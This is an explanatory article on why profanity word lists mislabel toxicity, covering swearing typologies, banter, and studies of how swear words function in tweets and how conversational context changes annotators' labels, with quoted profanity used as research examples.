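# Why keyword lists mislabel toxicity: profanity as cheering, banter and praise

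## How word lists flag messages, and what swearing is used for

A word list, or lexicon, is a fixed list of words or patterns, and a program flags any message that contains an entry. Forums, chat rooms and online games have used such lists since the 1990s to catch profanity (taboo words such as swear words) and slurs, which are words that conventionally insult people for belonging to a group. Many operators also use them for the harder task of finding toxic messages, meaning those likely to hurt people or drive them out of a conversation. But people also swear when they cheer, tease a friend or stub a toe, and a list that contains the swear word will flag these messages along with the insults.

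### From message to flag

A simple filter first normalises the text by converting capitals to lowercase, undoing common substitutions such as "1" for "i", and sometimes removing punctuation and spaces. It then searches for entries on the word list. It can match them anywhere in the text or only as whole words, or it can use patterns that cover several spellings. If it finds a match, it sends the message to a moderator, blocks it, or masks the word with asterisks.

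For example, a filter normalises the message "SH1T, what a save!" to "shit what a save". The first word is on the list, so the other players see "****, what a save!" The rest of the message, which contains the praise, does not affect the decision.

Each setting has a drawback. A filter that ignores spaces will catch "s h i t", but it will also find "ass" at the start of "as suspected". Users evade filters with look-alike letters from the Cyrillic alphabet, or with the soft hyphen, an invisible character that splits a word in two. Operators respond by adding patterns, which cause more accidental matches.

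Platforms tolerate mislabelling because word lists are fast, take almost no computing power and don't require anyone to collect thousands of labelled examples first. Anyone can check a decision by looking for the word on the list, and a moderator who dislikes the result can delete the entry. *Tackling Online Abuse*, a survey of detection methods by Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2019), adds that hand-written rules and lexicons carry over well from one kind of text to another. But they fail on sarcasm, misspellings and abuse that uses no rude words.

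A short list can also catch most swearing. Wang and colleagues (2014) found a swear word in about one in thirteen English tweets, and seven words made up about 90% of the swearing, as cited in *Investigating the role of swear words in abusive language detection tasks* (Pamungkas, Basile and Patti, 2022).

Researchers never much trusted word lists alone, though. In 1997, Spertus built the earliest documented system in the survey by Mishra and colleagues. It fed 47 hand-written linguistic rules into a program that learned from labelled messages. Such rules can, for instance, look for "you" followed by a profanity, a crude way to check whether the swearing is aimed at someone.

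### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a community posts 1,000 messages, and a word list flags the 100 that contain a listed word. Of those 100, 20 attack someone. Another 10 messages attack someone without using a listed word. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the list flags, here 20 out of 30, or 67%. The 80 harmless messages it flags are false positives, and the 10 attacks it misses are false negatives.

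Accuracy is a poor guide when attacks are rare. The list classifies 910 of the 1,000 messages correctly, but a filter that never flags anything would be right on 970. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. For the attacks, F1 is 31%. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Here it is 63%, the average of 31% for the attacks and 95% for the harmless messages.

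These figures all depend on where the list is used as well as on its entries. If a server of close friends uses the same list, and 100 messages again match but only 5 attack anyone, precision falls to 5%. So a vendor's precision figure from one site is weak evidence of the list's precision on another.

### Four ways a match can be wrong

Some filters flag a harmless word because it contains the letters of an offensive one. In April 1996 the profanity filter at AOL, an American internet provider, kept people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains "cunt". The error has been called the Scunthorpe problem ever since, and it still happens. In October 2026 Chaosium, which publishes role-playing games, said a primary reason for renaming the fictional god Shub-Niggurath was that content filters kept finding a racial slur in the name.

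A word list can also flag a harmless message when it matches a whole word, because the word may have another meaning. In October 2004, school computers in Britain blocked emails advertising the pantomime *Dick Whittington* because "Dick", here a man's name, was on the list.

The same swear word can also serve different functions in different messages. Pamungkas and colleagues compare two online comments. One tells somebody to move on to the next "f*cking question" and mind their own business, and the other reads "f*cking genius. Thank you". Both use the word in the same grammatical form, but only the first is an attack.

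The remaining errors concern stance, the speaker's attitude to the word. A gay man who calls himself queer repeats a term that others have used to insult gay people, but without their contempt. Someone who quotes an insult to complain about it also uses the word without contempt.

Better engineering fixes most errors of letters. Matching whole words keeps a filter from flagging Scunthorpe, and so does a whitelist, a list of exceptions that the filter lets through. A whitelist also prevents some errors of sense, since an operator can exempt a known title or surname. Neither remedy fixes errors of function or stance. In "f*cking genius", the filter matches exactly the word it was meant to catch. Telling thanks from an insult requires the rest of the sentence or context outside it.

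### What people do with swear words

Linguists do not fully agree on what swearing is. Andersson and Trudgill (1992) define it as language that refers to something taboo in the culture, is not meant literally, and expresses strong emotions and attitudes. *Why Swearing?*, a study of three swear words in Australian English, objects that many speakers count "cunt" as a swear word even when it is literal. That seems right, but the definition is still useful because much of the time a swear word conveys a feeling and refers to nothing in particular. An Australian court has held that "fuck" is obscene in its sexual sense but not as an expression of attitude. Lancaster University's *Many faces of swearing* (2020) points out that the feeling a swear word expresses does not have to be a bad one.

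The psychologist Steven Pinker sorts swearing by its purpose, and Harvard Gazette's *Why are you cursing?* (2025) quotes him on several of the types. Dysphemistic swearing (the opposite of euphemism) uses a taboo word because it is unpleasant, as when someone asks a dog owner to pick up the "dog sh*t". Idiomatic swearing uses stock phrases like "pissed off". Cathartic swearing is a reaction to something like hitting your head on a cupboard door. Abusive swearing humiliates or intimidates a person, for example by calling them a dick. The summary of Pinker's scheme by Pamungkas and colleagues includes a fifth type, emphatic swearing, which strengthens another word, as in "f*cking genius". Only abusive swearing is an attack by definition, though dysphemistic swearing may also feel like one to the listener.

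*The power of swearing* (Stapleton, Beers Fägersten and colleagues, 2022) traces the most widely cited division of swearing to Ross (1960) and Montagu (1967). It separates annoyance swearing, which relieves stress and mainly serves the speaker, from social swearing, which helps a group to bond. Insults don't fit obviously into either category, and Wajnryb (2005) added abusive swearing as a separate function. Allan and Burridge (2006) identify four overlapping types: social, abusive, stylistic (for emphasis or interest) and expletive (a burst of emotion).

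A typology doesn't show how often each kind of swearing occurs, so abuse could be one category in five and still account for most of the messages. Jay and Janschewitz (2008), in *The pragmatics of swearing*, offer some evidence that most face-to-face swearing is not abusive. In their field studies, most public swearing was conversational, and they never saw physical aggression follow in thousands of recorded incidents. This may not hold among strangers online. Jay and Janschewitz argue that swearing can be polite, impolite or neither. They count "This pie is pretty fucking good!" as polite because it promotes social harmony, and "You fucking asshole!" as rude because it deliberately attacks someone.

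To test how much the setting matters, they also asked 121 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to rate the offensiveness of 81 imagined situations on a scale from 1 to 7. In each, a dean, a student or a janitor said one of nine words, from "crap" to "cocksucker", in a dean's office, a dorm room or a parking lot. Speaker, place and word all affected the ratings, and the effect of each depended on the others. A student's swearing was entirely acceptable in a dorm room and very inappropriate in a dean's office, whereas a dean's swearing was more acceptable in the office than anywhere else on campus.

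This experiment gives word lists some support, since the choice of word made a large difference in every setting. But the ratings also varied with the rater. Among students whose first language was not English, those who became fluent at 12 or later gave an average rating of 4.13, compared with 3.01 for those who became fluent earlier. The scenarios also included only a speaker, a place and a word, with no surrounding sentence and no one being addressed.

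Beers Fägersten (2007), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Swear Word Offensiveness*, compared how offensive people found swear words on their own and in conversation. Sixty students at the University of Florida first rated twelve words in a list, from 1 (not offensive) to 10 (very offensive). They then rated swear words in six short dialogues that she had recorded on their campus. "Fuck" averaged 5.0 in the list, but the swear word in "Those are some fucking cool shoes" averaged about 2.5. "Motherfucker" scored 5.9 in the list, while "motherfucking", in a chat about where a shop keeps its stock, scored 3.7. Ratings did not drop for literal uses. When one student guessed that a friend was "out fucking his girlfriend", the swear word averaged 5.0.

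Her interviews suggest why the bare list drew higher scores. Four of the eleven students she interviewed had imagined the words as name-calling or otherwise offensive. One of them used every word on the list himself, but had scored each by how offensive it would be in an aggressive situation. A word list built by asking people how bad each word is will therefore partly reflect their opinions about insults, even when it is applied to messages that insult no one. None of the study's six dialogues contains an insult to anyone present, so it cannot show how much higher the ratings would be in a real attack.

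The averages also hide a good deal of disagreement, so a list with one severity score per word can reflect only some people's views. The most common single rating for "fuck" in the bare list was 1, but the average was 5.0. *Corpus pragmatic perspectives* reports that younger speakers in Britain agree less about how strong the word is and accept it more readily.

### Why friends insult each other

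Social swearing signals trust because swearing is forbidden elsewhere. Stapleton and colleagues phrase the message as "I trust you enough to swear in your presence". If everyone swore in front of everyone, swearing would not convey that trust. This explains a friendly "fuck" in a conversation between colleagues, but not banter, in which people insult a friend directly and the friend is pleased.

In 1983 the linguist Geoffrey Leech proposed the Banter Principle, which *A Pragmatic Study* (2016) quotes. Under this principle, a speaker can show solidarity with someone by saying something to them that is both obviously untrue and obviously impolite. Because both people know the remark is false, the listener concludes that the speaker doesn't mean it as a description and takes it to mean the reverse, that the two are close enough that the speaker needn't be polite.

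An insult can read as a compliment when it is plainly false. Suppose a player loses a match to a friend and writes, "You useless bastard." The friend has just won, so "useless" is absurd. If the player sends the same words to a stranger who has just lost the round for the whole team, they are an insult, because they may well be true, or the stranger may think the sender believes them. Being rude to a friend also shows some confidence that it won't start a quarrel, as it could with a stranger.

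Jonathan Culpeper, who studies impoliteness, calls this mock impoliteness, meaning language that is rude on the surface but not intended to offend. In 1996 he gave the example of "sounding" or "playing the dozens", a ritual exchange of insults that William Labov had studied in the Black community of New York. The game depends on a shared understanding that the allegations are untrue, so nobody can mistake them for real insults.

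Banter can go wrong or be abused. Kotthoff, in *Impoliteness and conversational joking*, describes humour as a frame that lowers an utterance's claim to truth, but one side can set up that frame without the other accepting it. Bullies also say they are "only joking", and laughter can bind a group together and exclude someone, sometimes at the same time. Stapleton and colleagues cite Dynel's (2012) study of YouTube comments, in which members of a single online community swore to abuse, to vent and to show affiliation. Knowing that a community likes to banter is therefore not enough to classify a given message.

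A filter has trouble telling a friend's "You useless bastard" from a stranger's because the words are the same and most of the evidence is outside the message. Telling them apart requires knowing who won, how well the two people know each other and what they said a minute earlier.

### Two different rules

Much of the argument over word filters confuses two rules that a platform might have, "no swearing here" and "no attacks on people". Many attacks contain swear words, but a message can break one rule without breaking the other. Dr Wilson, in Macquarie University's *Why do we swear?*, imagines someone praising a cake with the F-word. This compliment to the cook may still offend a guest who dislikes swearing, but that guest could complain only under the first rule.

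In *What the F*, published in The New Republic, Pinker recounts a similar dispute in American broadcasting in 2003. Accepting a prize at the Golden Globes, the singer Bono said on live television that it was "really, really, fucking brilliant". The Federal Communications Commission at first declined to punish the network, because its guidelines defined indecent material as material that portrayed sex, excretion or the body parts involved, and Bono had sworn only for emphasis. Doug Ose, a congressman from California, responded with a bill to ban eight words and phrases from the air in all their grammatical forms, regardless of meaning. Pinker notes that the bill would not have covered Bono's remark, because it listed verbs, adjectives, gerunds, participles and infinitives but left out adverbs, and "fucking" in "fucking brilliant" is an adverb.

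There are decent reasons to ban swearing. A children's game may have no use for it, and Pinker, who would keep government out of the matter, allows private media to set a house style. A word list can enforce such a ban fairly well, because the rule is about words. If 5 of the 100 matches in the earlier example of 1,000 messages were surnames or stray letters, and the other 95 contained real profanity, the list would have a precision of 95% under the rule "no swearing here" but only 20% under the rule "no attacks on people". An operator who adopts a list to ban swearing and then reads its flags as a measure of toxicity is using the same list to apply a different rule.

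The second rule needs information that a word list doesn't contain. Mishra and colleagues define abuse as an expression meant to denigrate or offend a particular person or group. Pamungkas and colleagues count swearing as abusive when the author intends to insult or abuse a target, and as not abusive when it is cathartic, humorous, conversational or reclaimed. Both definitions depend on intention and a target. They also cover many messages that contain no rude words. Mishra and colleagues cite a tweet from a collection labelled for racism and sexism whose full text, after the addressee's name, is 'Just "her body" right?' The annotators, who took the wider discussion into account, marked it as abusive, although it contains no words that a list would match.

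## What swear words were doing in 7,800 tweets

Typologies of swearing such as Pinker's don't include frequencies. Holgate, Cachola and colleagues (2018) reported some for Twitter in *Why Swear?* They collected 7,800 tweets that each contained a word from a swear-word list and had people label how every listed word was used. The labelers judged that 15.2% of the words were used aggressively. Because the list picked the tweets, this share is also a rough measure of how often the list would be right if someone used it to find attacks.

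### Collecting and labelling the tweets

The tweets came from Americans who had filled in a survey about their age, income, religion and politics. Holgate and colleagues searched the tweets for words listed on noswearing.com, an online dictionary of swear words, and added patterns for spellings such as "fuuuuuck" and "a$$". They first deleted 82 entries they did not consider unambiguously vulgar, including "penis", "blow", "gay" and "queer". An operator using the raw list would presumably flag even more harmless messages than this sample suggests.

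Some tweets contained several listed words, so there were 8,524 instances to label. For each instance, seven workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, chose one of six functions. Holgate and colleagues threw out the work of 150 of the 663 workers because their ratings agreed too little with everyone else's, and collected new ratings. No function got a majority in 10.6% of instances, so one of the researchers chose the label for those.

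The examples below all use the word "ass".

| Function | What the word does | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | Strengthens a statement or feeling | "today is a good ass day" | 29.8% |
| Emotion | Expresses the writer's own feelings or attitude, good or bad | "a pain in the ass" | 24.8% |
| Auxiliary | Is just a manner of speaking | "could save my ass on these exams" | 17.0% |
| Aggression | Serves to harm the person or group the tweet is about | "You are an ass" | 15.2% |
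| Non-vulgar | Has an innocent meaning, for example in a title | "Kick Ass 2" | 8.2% |
| Group identity | Marks the writer as a member of a social group | "a group of ass kickers" | 4.7% |

Emphasis and emotion together make up more than half of the instances. If the list were used to filter for attacks, its precision would be about 15%. That figure is per word, so a tweet with three swear words counts three times. Recall is unknown because nobody labelled the tweets that contained no listed word.

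The 8.2% of matches that were non-vulgar were words used in a different sense, which the list still caught after it had been pruned. Annotators judged "mick" non-vulgar every time and "cracker" 97.5% of the time. Older users and those who attended religious services more often had a larger share of non-vulgar matches, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.22. One likely reason is "hell", which was non-vulgar in 238 of 1,169 uses. Aggressive use had no significant correlation with age, gender, income, education, religion or politics.

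Studies of speech have found a similar pattern, at least for one word and one group. Love and Stenström (2023), in *Corpus-pragmatic perspectives on the contemporary weakening of fuck*, examined casual conversations among teenagers in and around London from the 1990s and 2010s. Most uses of "fuck" were idiomatic, emphatic or emotional. Potentially abusive uses were infrequent, even with literal references to sex counted among them. The teenagers were mostly talking to friends, which probably kept the number of attacks down. Twitter users often write to strangers, so the similar results offer some reassurance that the pattern in the tweets is not a fluke.

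### One word, several functions

Holgate and colleagues counted 856 instances of "fuck" in the tweets, including variant spellings but not "fucking", which they counted separately. The final labels were emotion for 345 instances, aggression for 246, emphasis for 190 and auxiliary for 75. Since 28.7% were labeled aggressive, a filter that flagged every "fuck" as an attack would be wrong about five times out of seven.

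To compare words with each other, Holgate and colleagues calculated the entropy of each, which measures how evenly a word's uses spread over the six functions. If p is the share of a word's uses that have a given function, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the functions and ln is the natural logarithm. A word that always has the same function has an entropy of 0, because its only share is 1 and ln 1 is 0. A word that has all six functions equally often has an entropy of ln 6, or about 1.79, which is the maximum.

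In these tweets, "fuck" expresses emotion in 40% of its uses, aggression in 29% and emphasis in 22%, and has an auxiliary function in 9%. This distribution has an entropy of 1.27 nats, so guessing the function of "fuck" from the word alone is about as hard as guessing among three or four equally likely functions (e^1.27 ≈ 3.6).

The average entropy was 0.835 for the 43 words that appeared more than ten times, and 0.930 for the 15 words that appeared at least a hundred times. The functions of the more common words were therefore harder to guess on average, which is a problem for word lists because common words produce most of the flags.

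Entropy treats all six functions alike, though, so it doesn't show how often a word is aggressive. "Shit" and "bitch" have nearly the same entropy, 1.17 and 1.19, but "shit" was aggressive in 59 of its 1,304 uses (4.5%) and "bitch" in 296 of 512 (58%). The aggressive share is more useful to a moderator deciding which words to keep on a list.

Some words are fairly good evidence of an attack. "Cunt" and "asshole" were each aggressive in about 86% to 87% of their uses. An operator could keep those words on the list and delete the ambiguous ones, but recall would fall, because "fuck" and "bitch" alone account for 542 of the roughly 1,300 aggressive instances in the data, about two fifths.

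### Cheers that puzzled the annotators

The annotators often disagreed about the functions of swear words. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.506, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Holgate and colleagues call this moderate and print some of the tweets that caused disagreement, including two cheers.

One tweet reads "ok knicks. we're winning. dont fuck it up." The writer wants the Knicks, a New York basketball team, to hold on to a lead. The swear word is auxiliary because "fuck it up" is an ordinary idiom for spoiling something. But the tweet is emotional, and annotators tended to confuse auxiliary uses in emotional tweets with expressions of emotion. The other tweet, "Fuck yeah", is so short that annotators could not agree on whether the word expressed an emotion or what it was aimed at.

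Cheers may be unusually prone to this problem because fans write short messages about a game they assume everyone else is watching. A word list would flag both tweets. A slightly more refined rule that looked for swearing in commands might do worse on the Knicks tweet than on many insults, since the tweet is a command addressed to somebody and contains a swear word.

Much of the disagreement behind the alpha of 0.506 was between one harmless function and another, which matters less to anyone who wants to find attacks. When the final label was emphasis, only 4% of the individual votes were for aggression, compared with 7% for emotion and auxiliary uses. Group identity was harder to tell from aggression, which received 17% of the votes. In Holgate and colleagues' example, "lmao yeah cause a bitch can't sing", the reader would need to know who is writing and about whom.

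Annotators also had trouble recognising actual aggression. For words whose final label was aggression, only 63% of individual votes had agreed. Given these percentages and the frequency of each function, a typical annotator would detect aggressive swearing with 63% recall and about 65% precision. These figures are slightly generous, because each annotator's vote helped decide the final label.

### Most negative swearing attacks nobody

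An operator might try to fix a word list by flagging swearing only in negative messages. The same tweets offer a test of this. In *Expressively vulgar*, Cachola, Holgate and colleagues (2018) asked nine people to rate each tweet's sentiment on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Of the 6,791 tweets with enough usable ratings, about 57% were negative, 26.5% neutral and 16.5% positive.

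About one in six tweets containing a listed word was positive. In one, someone remembers an old baseball video game and writes that "it was the shit", which is high praise. Without "the" it would be a complaint, and a list that contains only "shit" cannot tell the two apart.

The negative tweets are a bigger problem for the proposed repair. A filter for swearing in negative tweets would still be wrong most of the time, because most of them attack nobody. "U got some shitty weather Illinois", for example, criticizes only the weather. More than 3,800 of the 6,791 tweets are negative, while the full set of 7,800 has about 1,300 aggressive word instances. Even if each of those were in a different negative tweet, about two thirds of the negative tweets would contain none.

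Cachola and colleagues also deleted the swear words and had people rate the tweets again. Among tweets that had been positive, 34% became less positive, 15% became more positive and under 4% switched to negative. Among negative tweets, 40% became milder, 6% became harsher and 7% switched to positive. So when a swear word affected the rating, it mostly strengthened a feeling the rest of the tweet already conveyed. About 5% of the tweets became unintelligible, as would a phrase cut down to "it was the". Masking swear words with asterisks may have a weaker effect, since readers can often guess the word, but it also interferes with both praise and complaints.

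The researchers then trained neural networks to predict the ratings. They reported that giving a network the number of swear words in each tweet reduced its average error from 0.79 to 0.76 points. This looks like less of an improvement when the errors are separated by class. The network was off by 3 points on very positive tweets, almost exactly 2 on somewhat positive ones, almost exactly 1 on neutral ones, and 0.002 on somewhat negative ones. It rated "so fucking excited" as negative, for example. A program would get nearly the same errors by calling every tweet somewhat negative. Because that is the most common rating in the data, this strategy keeps the average error low, but it treats every swear word as a sign of mild displeasure.

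### Abusive or not abusive

In *Do You Really Want to Hurt Me?*, Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2020) asked only whether each swear word was abusive, not which of the six functions it served. They searched OLID, a collection of tweets that other researchers had labelled offensive or not offensive, for words on the noswearing.com list, leaving out only "ho" and "hard on" as too ambiguous. They found 1,511 swear words in 1,320 tweets. Two of the three researchers judged each word independently, and the third settled the 216 disagreements. The resulting dataset, SWAD, has 620 abusive and 891 non-abusive instances.

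Even in the tweets that OLID labels offensive, non-abusive swearing outnumbered abusive swearing, by 728 instances to 568. One of these tweets reads "I was definitely drunk as shit". Under OLID's definition, profanity alone can make a tweet offensive, so the label covers both swearing and attacks on people. Anyone who trains a program on such labels to find attacks is partly training it to find swearing. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) criticises the same kind of labelling, citing a tweet marked as offensive although its "Well FUCK" only adds emotional emphasis.

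There were also 52 abusive uses of swear words in tweets that OLID labels not offensive. The published example is a tweet that begins "bullshit there's rich liberals too". This may insult the other person or only dismiss what they said, and a stricter annotator might have labelled it non-abusive.

Pamungkas and colleagues added the tweet author's intention to their guidelines after a trial run, mainly because of reported speech. In one tweet, the writer complains that "Everyone saying fuck Russ" knows nothing about him. The words "fuck Russ" are an insult, but the writer is defending Russ, so the researchers classed the swearing as not abusive. Emojis sometimes made the intention clear as well. "ur a fucking dumbass fr" looks like an insult, but a laughing emoji with tears of joy helped the annotators read it otherwise. The annotators tended to disagree about tweets without such clues, such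 as "Lmfaoo! bitch".

Both datasets give figures for individual words.

| Word | Aggressive uses (Holgate and colleagues) | Abusive uses (Pamungkas and colleagues, 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| hell | 1.4% | 30.3% |
| shit | 4.5% | 33.8% |
| ass | 15.5% | 39.7% |
| fuck | 28.7% | 36.3% |
| bitch | 57.8% | 63.3% |
| asshole | 86.3% | 90.5% |

The words rank in the same order in both columns, except that "ass" and "fuck" are swapped, so the choice of word gives some information about whether a message is an attack. But the percentages differ a great deal, especially for the words near the top. A score for "shit" based on one collection would be badly wrong for the other.

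Part of the gap comes from the tweets. In 2022 Pamungkas and colleagues extended SWAD to 2,577 instances, including 1,000 from the data of Holgate and colleagues. They relabelled those 1,000 without seeing the original labels and judged about 20% of them abusive, compared with 41% of the words from OLID. The annotators and the definition were the same both times, so the difference must come mostly from which tweets each collection contains.

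### Why half of the "aggression" was not abusive

In the relabelled tweets, Holgate's annotators had given 127 instances of swearing the label "aggression". Pamungkas and colleagues judged 61 of these not abusive, although they had expected nearly all of them to be abusive. Of the 205 instances that they did judge abusive, only 66 had the label "aggression".

The first mismatch comes largely from the requirement of a target. Holgate and colleagues asked whether a word served to harm the person or group the tweet was about, and a crowd worker who sensed hostility could easily say yes. Pamungkas and colleagues counted swearing as abusive only if the author intended to insult or abuse a particular person or group. "My bullshit radar is on full force today" sounds hostile, and the writer may have had someone in mind, but the tweet mentions no such person, so the swearing is not abusive under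 the second definition.

The opposite mismatch, where a word was labelled abusive but not aggressive, has more to do with the form of the question. Holgate's annotators had to choose exactly one function for each word. In an insult such as "you fucking liar", "fucking" emphasises "liar", and an annotator who chooses emphasis cannot also choose aggression. Pamungkas and colleagues asked whether the word contributed to an abusive message, and here it plainly does. Of the 139 abusive instances without the aggression label, Holgate's annotators had assigned 62 to emotion, 33 to auxiliary use, 21 to emphasis, 18 to group identity and 5 to non-vulgar use.

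The 15.2% figure only approximates the share of swear words found in attacks. It leaves out many words that merely support an insult made by the rest of the tweet, and it includes some hostility aimed at nobody in particular. These two errors did not cancel out in the relabelled tweets, where Pamungkas and colleagues found 205 abusive words and the original labels had 127 aggressive ones. Under the broader definition, a list's precision on these tweets would therefore be nearer 20% than 13%, which is still low.

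The difference in definitions doesn't explain all 61 cases, however. Another of them was the "Damn" in a tweet about gaining ten pounds over the summer, which ends with a laugh. It harms nobody under either definition, so the original label was probably a mistake. The second set of judgments is also noisy. On the added tweets, agreement between Pamungkas and colleagues' annotators was 0.516 by Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, compared with the 0.708 they reported for the first batch.

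### Predicting the function from context

If people can often tell from a tweet what function a swear word serves, a program might learn to do so too. Holgate and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier that used the word's functions in the training data, the content of the tweet, the number of positive and negative words, and the grammar and type of the neighbouring words. Its macro F1 over the six functions was 67.4, compared with 7.8 for a program that always guesses emphasis.

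The researchers then removed one kind of information at a time. Without the word's past record, macro F1 fell to 55.3, so knowing which word was used helps a good deal, but the surrounding text is informative even without it. Removing the counts of positive and negative words lowered the score by only 0.1, which fits the finding that mood is a poor guide to function. Non-vulgar uses were the easiest to recognise, with an F1 of 81.4, and group identity was the hardest, with 56.5. The F1 for aggression was 65.6, close to the roughly 64 calculated above for a typical annotator. Because the labels are so noisy, a much higher score might have meant little.

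Holgate and colleagues also added their six predicted function scores to the inputs of an existing classifier that sorts tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language and neither. Its F1 for hate speech rose from 33.6 to 39.7, which is still poor, and its average F1 across the three classes rose from 69.3 to 73.0. The gain suggests that some of the classifier's errors came from treating all swearing alike.

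Models trained on SWAD to detect abusive swearing missed much of it. In the 2020 paper, a classifier given only the swear word itself found 38% of the abusive uses. Adding neighbouring words, sentiment, emotion and grammar raised this to about 49%. BERT, a neural language model that Google released in 2018, found 69%, but its test set contained just 65 abusive words. On the extended data, the same approach found only 39%. The best of the ten models that Pamungkas and colleagues tried in 2022 was a version of BERT with the swear word marked in the text. It found 62.5% of the abusive words, and about 71% of the words it flagged were abusive.

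Pamungkas and colleagues also fed their best model's predictions into programs for detecting abuse. This improved results on three collections of tweets about women and immigrants, but not on the tweets that Holgate and colleagues had used for their hate-speech test. Pamungkas's team attributes this to abusive swearing in both the hate speech and the merely offensive tweets in that collection, so knowing that a swear word is abusive does little to separate them.

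All these scores come from an earlier generation of language technology. Recent tests of large language models ask a broader question, whether a whole comment is toxic, but they also show whether offensive words still cause false alarms. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, news comments that human raters had not found toxic. Every model wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with offensive terms than of those without. Larger models made fewer such mistakes than smaller ones from the same group. The study defined offensive terms as words of explicit hostility or discrimination, so it gives little evidence of how models treat the "fucking" in "so fucking excited".

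Roughly half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive term. This is less surprising given that harmless comments without such terms outnumbered those with them by more than three to one in each of the three datasets. But a model that processes the whole message can also make mistakes that no word list would make. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, labeled "Yes you are." as toxic.

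The word "you" may partly explain that example. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on 1.25 million news comments. Of the comments that most human raters considered harmless, the model flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those that used "you" or a related form at least four times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. The model labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you".

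SWAD's definition of abusive swearing depends on whether a message is aimed at someone, which word lists can't detect. Haiku's errors suggest that a program can also give too much weight to signs of a target, since cheers and thanks are addressed to someone too, as is the tweet to the Knicks.

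## The same tweets labelled with and without the conversation before them

People who label tweets for research usually see each tweet on its own, so they have to guess whom the writer is talking to and in what tone. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli had crowd workers label the same 8,018 tweets twice, once with the earlier tweets in the thread and once without. The workers called 18% of the tweets abusive when they read them alone, and 10% when they could read the thread.

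### Two rounds of labels

The tweets came from a collection of about 100,000 that Founta and colleagues published in 2018. Menini and colleagues kept those that were still on Twitter in the late summer of 2019 and followed at least one other tweet in a thread. They could still find only 38% of the hateful and abusive tweets, compared with 55% of the rest. The worst abuse is therefore probably underrepresented, and a larger share of the remaining tweets may be excusable in context.

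Three native English speakers labelled each tweet, and the majority label was used. In the first round, they saw the thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the tweets without the threads, so a change of personnel is unlikely to explain the difference between the rounds. Any memory of the threads would, if anything, have made the two rounds' labels more alike.

| Earlier tweets in the thread | Tweets | Abusive when read alone | Abusive when read in context |
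|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,493 | 20.0% | 11.6% |
| 2 to 5 | 3,355 | 18.1% | 9.7% |
| 6 or more | 1,170 | 14.1% | 6.2% |
| All | 8,018 | 18.4% | 10.0% |

Tweets with the longest context were labelled abusive least often, but they looked less abusive even without it. Showing the context lowered the share labelled abusive by about 8 percentage points in all three length groups. The relative drop grew with context length, from 42% to 56%, which is modest evidence that a longer thread clears up more misunderstandings.

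### Why the labels changed

One tweet reads "I'm fucking hanging up now", followed by a click. Read alone, it looks like the end of a quarrel. In the tweet before it, another user plans to phone someone who has not answered an email and ask whether they are "fucking handling it, or fucking ignoring it", and ends with "Wish me luck." The user who writes about hanging up is playing the person being called and borrows the caller's swear word, so a word list would flag both tweets.

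The tweet "Hell yeah bitches hate that shit" is a less clear-cut example. It replies to someone joking that they will stop using the word "bitch" for women some time next week. Menini and colleagues think the two are friends and read the reply as a sort of joke. It probably is one between the two of them, but a woman who came across the thread might find the reply worse in context.

Profanity accounts for much of the change. Menini and colleagues checked each tweet against a published list of profanities and calculated the phi coefficient between containing profanity and being labelled abusive. The coefficient is 0 if two yes-or-no properties are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. It was 0.77 when the workers read the tweets alone and 0.39 when they read the thread.

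### Labels that share the filter's mistake

To measure false positives, researchers compare a filter's flags with human labels and treat the labels as correct. If the annotators saw only the message, they may have labelled it toxic because of the same word that triggered the filter. Researchers would then count a shared mistake as a correct flag.

The published figures are enough to estimate the size of the effect for a word list. Let p be the share of tweets that contain a listed word, q the share labelled abusive and φ the phi coefficient. The list's precision is then

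precision = q + φ √( q(1 − q)(1 − p) / p ).

If 20% of the tweets contained profanity, the list would have a precision of 78% against the labels made without context and 33% against the labels made with context. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact share of tweets with profanity. A phi of 0.77 is possible only if that share is between about 12% and 28%, and over that range the precision is at least 67% against the labels made without context and at most 42% against those made with it.

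Some figures for aggressive swearing on Twitter may be too high for this reason. Holgate and colleagues' annotators, who also judged tweets without the surrounding conversation, called 15.2% of swear words aggressive. The same problem affects comparisons between filters. A filter that correctly lets the phone-call joke through would be marked wrong if the annotators had seen only the last line.

Labels made in context can also be wrong. In an open thread on Twitter, a deleted tweet can leave a gap, so the message above a reply may not be the one it answers. Crowd workers may also skim the context. When Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, showed annotators several earlier comments, the workers tended to ignore them completely. The team then showed only the previous comment and the discussion title, and asked a question about the previous comment to make sure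 people read it.

### When context makes a message worse

That study found the opposite effect from Menini and colleagues. It used comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. In a set of 250 comments, context raised the share labelled toxic from 4.4% to 6.4%. Nine comments gained the toxic label and four lost it, too few to establish which way context shifts the labels. But in a larger experiment, annotators who saw the context labelled 151 of 10,000 comments toxic, while annotators who didn't see it labelled 59 of a different 10,000 toxic.

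The two results may be more compatible than they seem. Few of the Wikipedia comments looked toxic on their own, so context could correct few false alarms, but it could reveal plenty of sarcasm that looked polite. By contrast, almost a fifth of Menini and colleagues' tweets looked abusive on their own, often because of a swear word. The extra question may also have made the Wikipedia annotators more alert to hostility.

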